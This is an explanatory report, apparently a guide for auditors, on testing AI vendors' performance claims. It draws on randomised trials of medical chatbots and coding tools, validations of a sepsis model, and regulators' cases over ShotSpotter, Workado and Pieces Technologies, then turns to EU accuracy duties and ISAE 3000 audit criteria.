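Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations of why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Models may have some general ability, comparable to IQ in people, that helps with everything, or AI companies may work on many fields separately before each release. The difference matters to a buyer because a general ability should carry over to work that no benchmark covers. If companies instead improve one field at a time, a model could rank near the top on every benchmark and still be poor at a job nobody trained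 it to do.

On easy work, a correct benchmark ranking may make no practical difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for long, difficult or complex tasks, but judges that for most purposes it will not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5. The evidence so far supports using benchmarks to rule out models that are far behind, but gives little support for using them to choose between close rivals.

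### How much better prompting and feedback could help

METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with code quality and project conventions, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It is plausible that prompting would help, since a model can't follow rules that nobody has shown it. A model's misunderstanding of the fault is harder to fix this way, because the instructions would have to contain part of the solution.

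The software around a model also affects its score. METR used patches that Epoch AI had generated with its own agent software, which tends to produce lower scores than developers publish. The Center for AI Safety now runs each model in the strongest commercially available software for its family, with only minor changes, to stay close to how people use the models at work. Scores from a generic set-up may therefore be too low for a buyer who will use better software, and a developer's scores may be too high for a buyer who won't.

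Feedback could bring more of an agent's work up to professional standards, but someone has to spend time giving it. Suppose a maintainer needs 60 minutes to write a repair herself and 10 minutes to review an agent's patch, and that 40% of the patches are acceptable. If she writes the repair herself whenever she rejects a patch, each repair takes her 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46 minutes on average. If she first spends 15 more minutes on comments and a second review for each rejected patch, and this makes half of them acceptable, the average falls to 10 + 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 37 minutes.

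Longer reviews can cancel the benefit even if the acceptance rate stays the same. If the maintainer gives no feedback, the agent stops saving her time once a review takes 24 minutes.

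## Do good test results carry over to outcomes when people use the system?

A maintainer who accepts a patch is approving the system's output. An outcome is what happens to people afterwards, such as whether a project ships sooner or a patient recovers. Good outputs can leave outcomes unchanged if the user asks the wrong question, misunderstands the answer or doesn't act on it, or if they would have done just as well without the system.

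A grader can judge an output by itself, but an outcome means little without a comparison. Suppose complaints about refunds fall from 8% of requests in December to 5% in January, after the shop switches on its agent. The agent deserves credit for the three points only if complaints would otherwise have stayed at 8%, and late Christmas parcels may explain the difference. The quantity the shop wants is

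effect = outcome with the system − outcome for the same cases without it

Nobody can observe both halves for the same customer, so an auditor has to estimate the missing one.

### Three ways to make the comparison

A before-and-after comparison measures outcomes with the system against outcomes before it was introduced. This requires few resources, but the effects of other changes over the same period can be mistaken for effects of the system. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built decision trees into its medical records in 2019 and 2020. Within 12 months, adherence to treatment guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to more than 90%. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rise to both the software and other quality programmes that Penda ran at the same time, and the figures don't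 show how much each contributed.

In a staged introduction, some branches or staff get the system first and the rest serve as the comparison until their turn comes. A busy season then affects both groups, so it is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the system. Drawing lots for the order prevents a manager from starting with the most enthusiastic branch, which could bias the comparison.

A randomised trial decides entirely by chance who uses the system, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. The result is an average for the people who took part, the outcome the researchers chose and the version they tested, so it doesn't show whether another workplace would benefit equally. The trial also needs people who will accept working without the system.

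### Chatbots and medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Participants were assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted health website.

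When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. Without a control group, an auditor might have credited the chatbots with every correct answer their users gave.

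The transcripts show roughly where the models' knowledge went missing.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Names one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the first loss occurred because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the first message gave only some of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also misread messages and gave inconsistent advice. Two people described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

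The second loss was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but only about a third of the final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. In participants' final lists, 38.7% of conditions were correct, only slightly more, so participants apparently couldn't tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

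Neither of the usual low-cost alternatives to testing with people predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Many agent benchmarks, including τ-bench, use simulated customers, so their scores may also be poor predictors of results with real users.

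The trial also has limits. The participants were reading about symptoms rather than suffering from them, so they may have tried less hard than a frightened patient would. Giving a model the full scenario also overstates how well it would do in practice, because real patients don't arrive with a complete written history. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. A current model may ask better questions before it answers, which would reduce the first loss, but the trial didn't test this.

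### Developers who thought they were faster

In medicine, the users at least had no strong reason to think they had done well. Experienced programmers seem better placed to judge whether a tool helps them, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that they misjudged even the direction of the effect. This was METR's first trial on the subject. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured

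change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. AI instead increased the developers' time by 19%, though they believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. The raw average time was 34% higher with AI, but the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder, and the published 19% estimate corrects for that.

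Checking the AI's work contributed to the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, plus 4% waiting for it. They also knew their projects better than the AI did, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. When they could use AI, they produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. An auditor who measured productivity by lines of code would therefore have reported a large gain, even though the tool slowed developers down.

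That result applies to tools from early 2025, and METR (2026) now thinks AI probably speeds developers up. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, developers from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
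| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR considers the developers and tasks missing from the trial a larger problem. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI.

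A trial's result can depend heavily on which tasks developers submit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 80% on the other half, and that all the tasks take equally long by hand. The average saving is 45%. If the developer submits only the first kind, the measured saving is 10%, even if the trial is run perfectly. Timing tasks has also become harder, since a developer may work on something else while an agent runs.

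When a trial breaks down like this, the obvious substitute is to ask people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents gave median answers ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an attractive dashboard that nobody needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed tenfold gains on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

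Work records don't rely on people's memory, but they still don't measure how valuable the work is. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. He based this on Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which the first trial gives reason to question. Still, a factor of eight leaves far more room for error than 47% did.

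### A tool that improved decisions

Penda Health's later experience is more encouraging. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes in the background during a visit. It shows a green mark when it finds no concerns, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, but still makes every decision.

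In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate a sample of 5,666 of the study's nearly 40,000 visits, without telling them which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

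At first, however, clinicians often ignored the alerts. Penda could see this because the tool also ran silently for the other half of clinicians, recording the alerts they would have received. In the first month, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group. A buyer who installed the same tool without the coaching might see little benefit.

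The physicians saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the record and not in the care. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors work for Penda. Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

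The lower error rates, which OpenAI described as an "outcome", are only a step towards better outcomes for patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain the difference, and only about four in ten patients answered. An auditor also could not have judged the quality of care by whether patients went elsewhere. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

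A second trial at Penda, run mostly by outside researchers, used patients' health as its main measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinicians in 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had it (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose clinicians didn't (2.0%).

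The raw count of treatment failures was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The adjustment is reasonable because patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. But because the result changes direction with the adjustment, it is weak evidence of a benefit.

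The trial is stronger evidence against a large effect on treatment failure than against a small one. About 98% of patients did well with or without the tool, so even a very good tool could have prevented few failures. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. When failures are this rare, the quality of decisions may be the best practical measure for an auditor, as long as the report doesn't present better decisions as better health.

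### The same alarm in another hospital

Both Penda studies tested the tool in the clinics it was built for. An older case shows what can happen when a system is used somewhere new. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US supplier of medical-records software, sold hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

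*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, which the paper called substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so for every 1,000 stays the model would have flagged about 190 and caught about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases.

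University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. He attributed the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection, in which case even an accurate prediction could give the doctor no new information.

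Epic released a new version in 2022 that dealt with these criticisms and let each hospital tune the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems.

| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
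| AUC that Epic reported | Higher than outside tests found | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the alarm catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This time, the developer's figures held up. But the score at which the alarm caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. Even this large study doesn't show whether the alarm saves lives, which Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

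### Where the benefit gets lost

People can waste good advice by ignoring it, and they can also be harmed by following bad advice. A simple calculation covers both for any yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a refund. Let R be the share of cases in which the person alone would be wrong and the advice is right, and W the share in which the person would be right and the advice is wrong. In all other cases they agree. If the person follows the advice in a fraction r of the first group and a fraction w of the second, then

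change in correct decisions = R × r − W × w

Suppose the shop's staff decide 80% of refunds correctly, the agent gives correct advice on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Then the staff are wrong and the agent is right in 18% of cases (R), and the staff are right and the agent is wrong in 8% (W).

| How staff treat advice they disagree with | Change | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow it | +10 points | 90% |
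| Follow it half the time | +5 points | 85% |
| Follow 20% of the good advice and 80% of the bad | −2.8 points | 77.2% |
| Follow only the good advice | +18 points | 98% |

The same agent, with the same 90% accuracy, can therefore make decisions better or worse. Some Oxford participants relied on the wrong signal; one explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". In the second Penda trial, ignoring advice was probably the bigger problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%.

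Users' skill also affects the result. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students may know better than the Oxford participants which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to take seriously. But because the cases were written, the trial doesn't show that patients would benefit.

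### What to measure when trials are too slow

Developers object that trials evaluate products that buyers can no longer get by the time the results are published, and the publication dates support them. The Oxford results appeared in February 2026, about 16 months after the last participant finished, and the second Penda trial, published in June 2026, reported results for GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

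But much of the delay came after the data were collected. The Oxford team collected all its responses in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The main period of Penda's first study lasted seven weeks. An auditor who reports to one buyer doesn't have to wait for a journal, and can reuse the scenarios and scoring rules on the next version of the model.

For the refund agent, the auditor could start by running it silently, as Penda did. Staff decide each request as usual while the agent records what it would have done. After a few weeks, the auditor can see how accurate the agent is on the shop's own cases, and how often it disagrees with staff and turns out to be right. The auditor can repeat the silent run with little effort whenever the vendor changes the model. A silent run can't show how staff or customers will react to the agent.

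To find that out, the shop can switch the agent on for a random half of incoming requests and compare the two halves on wrong payments, repeat contacts and staff time, including time spent checking. If the agent only advises staff, it is better to randomise by employee, because people learn from a tool and apply what they learn to cases where it is switched off. At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check of some part of the notes came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they had begun to avoid mistakes before it could point them out.

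If staff refuse to work without the agent, the auditor can borrow from METR's plans for its next experiments. These include shorter, better-paid trials and a fixed set of tasks, so that participants can't pick ones that suit the tool. The older Oxford trial no longer shows how good current chatbots are, but it gives an auditor good reason to record whether customers told the refund agent which order they meant and whether they understood its answer.

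## What have regulators and public auditors found when they checked vendors' claims?

Regulators and public auditors mostly examine AI products already in use. In three completed US cases, they checked accuracy figures for a gunshot detector, a detector of AI-written text, and a program that summarises patients' records.

None of the examiners ran the product on new test cases. New York City's auditors worked from police records. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, used test results that the model's developers had put online. The Texas attorney general announced a conclusion without giving a measured error rate. The vendors' figures in the New York and FTC cases measured something narrower than a buyer would probably assume. The public record does not show whether the vendor's figure in the Texas case was right.

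### ShotSpotter: 90% of gunfire, or 13% of alerts

ShotSpotter listens for gunfire through more than 2,000 sensors in New York City. Software classifies each suspicious sound, and an employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, reviews it before the police get an alert. The city's contract requires the system to detect 90% of ordinary outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers and to locate it within 25 metres. SoundThinking calls this a 90% accuracy rate.

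The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives the formula behind that rate:

performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

Every alert counts as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun, so false alarms raise the score. In July 2022, Manhattan had 95 alerts and 18 known shootings without an alert, for a score of 84%. If the system had sent another 67 alerts for backfiring cars, the score would have been 90%.

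The formula also counts alerts without confirmation, but it counts a miss only if the police learn of the shooting some other way and tell the vendor. Two rough calculations apply the same standard to both. The second uses SoundThinking's statement that 75% to 80% of shootings are not reported to 911.

| Manhattan, July 2022 | Calculation | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| The contract's formula | 95 / (95 + 18) | 84% |
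| Confirmed shootings only, if 20% of alerts were confirmed, as in the whole city that month | 19 / (19 + 18) | 51% |
| All gunfire, if every alert was real and the police heard of only 20–25% of the misses | 95 / (95 + 72 to 90) | 51–57% |

Manhattan was the system's worst borough, so the results would probably be better elsewhere.

The auditors largely upheld the claim as measured under the contract. In 2022, ShotSpotter met its target everywhere except Manhattan, where it fell short in 8 of 12 months, and the city received credits for two quarters. From January to June 2023, it exceeded 90% in all five boroughs. The auditors also found the vendor's bills accurate.

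They then measured the share of alerts that the police confirmed as shootings, a measure the contract does not include. Confirmation requires evidence such as a weapon, shell casings, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call. The share was 20% in July 2022, 17% in September 2022, and between 8% and 13% in the first six months of 2023.

In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), traced 47 to something else, such as firecrackers (5%), and could not determine what caused the other 771 (82%). The share of alerts caused by gunfire could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 95%.

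SoundThinking (2024) replied that the audit "measures the wrong thing". It argued that a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody fired, because revolvers don't eject their casings, shooters pick casings up, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts and argued that an untrained listener can hear gunshots in them. It also complained that the auditors had not let it check their findings before publication. The auditors had sent drafts only to the police department, which runs the contract.

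SoundThinking is right that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily a false one. Brad Lander, the comptroller at the time, treated unconfirmed alerts as false when he later said that the system sends officers out to backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. But nobody can tell from recordings that the vendor selected how many of the 771 alerts were real. Independent experts could have listened to a random sample of the alerts, or the police could have followed a sample through later investigations. The police department did not record whether detectives later confirmed a shooting.

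The police defended ShotSpotter on other grounds, mainly that it gets officers to the scene sooner. Published data suggested that they arrived about five minutes sooner, but the comparison was with 911 calls about all kinds of critical incidents, including burglaries. When the auditors compared ShotSpotter alerts with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, the difference in June 2023 was 1 minute 38 seconds. The police replied that people may wait minutes before they call, a delay that neither the police nor the auditors could measure.

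ShotSpotter also alerted the police to shootings that nobody had reported. Of the 122 confirmed shootings that month, 33 had no matching 911 call. Officers spent 426.9 hours on alerts they did not confirm, or about 13 hours for each of those 33 shootings, assuming one officer attended each alert. Whether that is a good use of police time depends on what officers found at the 33 scenes and how many of the unconfirmed alerts were real.

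The monthly figures may not represent the whole period, and the auditors warn that their results are "not projectable". They picked July 2022 because performance against the contract was lowest then, and September 2022 because it was the latest month available. They added the 2023 months after finding low rates in the first two.

The auditors recommended that the city not renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation. The police disagreed and said nobody had proposed a better standard to them. In February 2025 Lander's office sent the renewal back because of procedural faults, including an extra year that the city's rules did not allow. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) states that the audit played no part in that decision. Thirteen days later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a renewal worth about $21.8 million.

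### Workado: 98.3% on a different kind of text

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. The tool was aimed mainly at marketers, and unlimited use cost $49 a month. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

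The 98.3% figure measured accuracy, the share of texts that the tool puts in the right category. The problem was the choice of texts. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the model was built not by Workado but by students in Norway, who developed it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic text, and Workado never tested the tool on the marketing copy that its customers submitted.

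The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC concluded that the tool would do barely better than a coin toss for a marketer who wanted to know whether AI-written copy would be detected.

That comparison makes the tool look worse than it probably was. Suppose both figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts. Then

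74.5% = (53.2% + share of human texts classified correctly) / 2

and the model classified 95.8% of human texts correctly. It would have missed nearly half the AI-written texts but wrongly flagged only about 4% of human ones, whereas a coin would flag half of both. The FTC's press release added to the confusion by calling 53% the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content. The advertised 98.3% was still far too high for that content on either measure.

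Workado agreed to a consent order, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC approved the final order, which contained no fine, by three votes to none in August 2025. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company must also keep that evidence and notify customers. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The proposed terms, most of which run for 20 years, also required Workado to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

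### Pieces Technologies: fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the product.

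Readers can't tell from the advertised figures what makes a hallucination severe, who decides, or what the 100,000 refers to. If it refers to summaries, then by the rule of three, Pieces would need to have checked about 300,000 of them without finding a severe error to support the claim. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. If it refers to sentences, and a summary has 20 of them, checking 15,000 summaries would be enough. But the claim would then allow a severe error in one of every 5,000 summaries, 20 times the rate under the first reading.

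The Texas Attorney General (2024) described Pieces' metrics as "likely inaccurate" in a press release announcing the settlement. The release doesn't give a corrected rate or explain how investigators reached that view. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. It also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement.

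Pieces paid no penalty. According to *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a summary of the agreement by the law firm WilmerHale, whenever Pieces advertises a performance figure in the next five years, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell users about the product's known limitations and how misuse could harm patients.

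A hospital can't tell from this case whether Pieces' summaries were safe, but it can take from the agreement useful questions to ask any vendor that advertises a very low error rate. The option of an independent auditor helps if the method contains trade secrets, though the hospital would need to know what the auditor had tested.

### Evidence before advertising

The FTC brought the Workado case under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A company that advertises how well its product performs must have adequate evidence when it makes the claim. The complaint therefore alleges that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado could not substantiate it at the time. The FTC can prove the second allegation without finding out the true rate. A vendor that made up its 90% figure for refunds could be in breach even if an auditor later measured 91%.

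The evidence also has to fit the claim. A test on research abstracts cannot support a promise about marketing copy, however well the students ran it. Similarly, testing a refund agent only on requests in English would not support a vendor's advertising it for every language.

States have their own consumer-protection laws, and Texas acted under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division, whose decisions are not legally binding but create a public record that regulators and claimants' lawyers can use. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists recurring problems the Division has found in AI advertising, including a lack of objective evidence and demonstrations that imply performance the product cannot consistently deliver. A video showing only an agent's one good attempt out of eight would be such a demonstration.

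Federal cases continued in 2026. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders totalling $930,000 over the "Active Listening" advertising service. That case did not require an accuracy test because the service allegedly did no listening. The FTC also accused the start-up Air AI of misrepresenting its services' performance and deceiving small businesses about likely earnings and refund guarantees. The settlement bans Air AI and its owners from marketing business opportunities. CFO Dive reports that the settlement includes an $18 million judgment, largely suspended because the operators cannot pay it, and that they will pay $50,000.

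These outcomes suggest that a buyer shouldn't count on a regulator to recover its money. A contract can provide a quicker remedy. New York gets a credit of two weeks' fees when ShotSpotter misses its performance target in a borough for at least two months of a quarter. But the contract's formula doesn't count false alarms, so the city gets nothing back for them.

### How common are false claims?

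Three cases can't show how often vendors' claims are false. The FTC and the Texas attorney general chose theirs because they suspected deception. The New York auditors examined a product that was already controversial and started with a bad month. Regulators also rarely announce when they investigate a company's claim and find nothing wrong. Estimating how common false claims are would require testing a random sample of advertised figures.

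Outside examiners have confirmed some vendors' figures. ShotSpotter met its contractual target most of the time, and the study of Epic's new sepsis model in four hospital systems confirmed the developer's figures. The cases mainly show how a precise figure can mislead. ShotSpotter's figure left out false alarms, and Workado's was based on the wrong kind of text. The error rates in these cases are no guide to those of current products, because the products examined date from 2024 or earlier.

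### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The US rule applies only to claims that a company chooses to make. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the accuracy. If these rules covered a text detector such as Workado's, the provider would have to disclose that the detector worked much less well outside academic writing.

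These duties do not apply yet. A Digital Omnibus amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. An ordinary shop's refund agent belongs to neither group.

The Act does not set a minimum accuracy or specify how to measure it. A provider could declare 90% accuracy using a formula like ShotSpotter's, though a careful reader would at least see that the formula leaves out false alarms. For most of the listed fields, providers assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to verify the figure before the product goes on sale.

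Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, including standards on accuracy. The organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the duties. In October 2025 they adopted measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

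A provider that follows a finished standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC TS 4213, an international specification from 2022, already covers how to measure systems that sort things into categories, such as text detectors. Following it does not create that legal presumption, and it was not written for agents that take a series of actions.

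## How does an auditor test a claim of task success from start to finish?

Until a finished standard covers agents, an auditor has to borrow a procedure from another field, and accounting has the most to offer. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for professional accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), applies to checks on statements other than past financial results. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) adapted accounting practice to algorithms in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. Their "criterion audit" is an independent check of a system against published requirements, ending in a pass or a fail. They had already used it on hiring software in New York City, where a law requires bias audits. They are all affiliated with BABL AI, which carries out such audits, so they have experience with the approach and a commercial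 interest in it.

### Writing down the claim

ISAE 3000 separates three things that people easily confuse: what someone measured, the criteria they applied, and the result. For the refund vendor, these are the agent's handling of requests, the definition of "correctly", and the figure of 90%. The auditor has to find out whether applying that definition to the agent's handling of requests gives 90%, while the shop decides whether the agent is worth buying.

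The standard also distinguishes three roles. The vendor measured the agent's work and makes the claim, the auditor examines the claim and signs a conclusion, and the "intended users" will rely on that conclusion. Here the intended users are the shop and perhaps other shops considering the same agent. Either the vendor or the shop may hire the auditor.

The vendor's advertisement is too vague to test, so the auditor rewrites it and asks the vendor to agree:

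> In November 2026, version 4.2 of the agent, with this shop's settings and without help from staff, correctly resolved at least 90% of the refund requests of up to $100 that customers sent by chat.

The version number prevents a later argument about which model failed. The $100 limit excludes the larger refunds that the policy reserves for staff, so the agent isn't marked down for correctly handing them over. "At least" makes the target a minimum, so 88% would fall short. If the vendor won't agree to any wording, the auditor can test the claim as an ordinary buyer would understand it from the advertisement, and explain that choice in the report.

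### Judging whether the criterion is suitable

Under ISAE 3000, criteria need five qualities. The definitions in the table follow ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, and the auditing website ciferi.

| Quality | Meaning | A refund criterion that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It helps readers make their decision | The agent replies within ten seconds |
| Completeness | It omits nothing that could change the conclusion | The right amount reaches the customer, whether or not the agent checked who they were |
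| Reliability | Different people who apply it get similar results | The agent treats the customer fairly |
| Neutrality | It doesn't favour one conclusion | The vendor may leave out requests that it considers unusual |
| Understandability | Readers all take it to mean the same thing | The agent "resolves" the request, where silence counts as a resolution |

ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?* adds that auditors may presume established criteria to be suitable, but not criteria that a company wrote for itself. The vendors' definitions of a resolution are all of the second kind. It also names completeness as the quality that auditors most often overlook. The ShotSpotter formula, for instance, was clear but left out false alarms.

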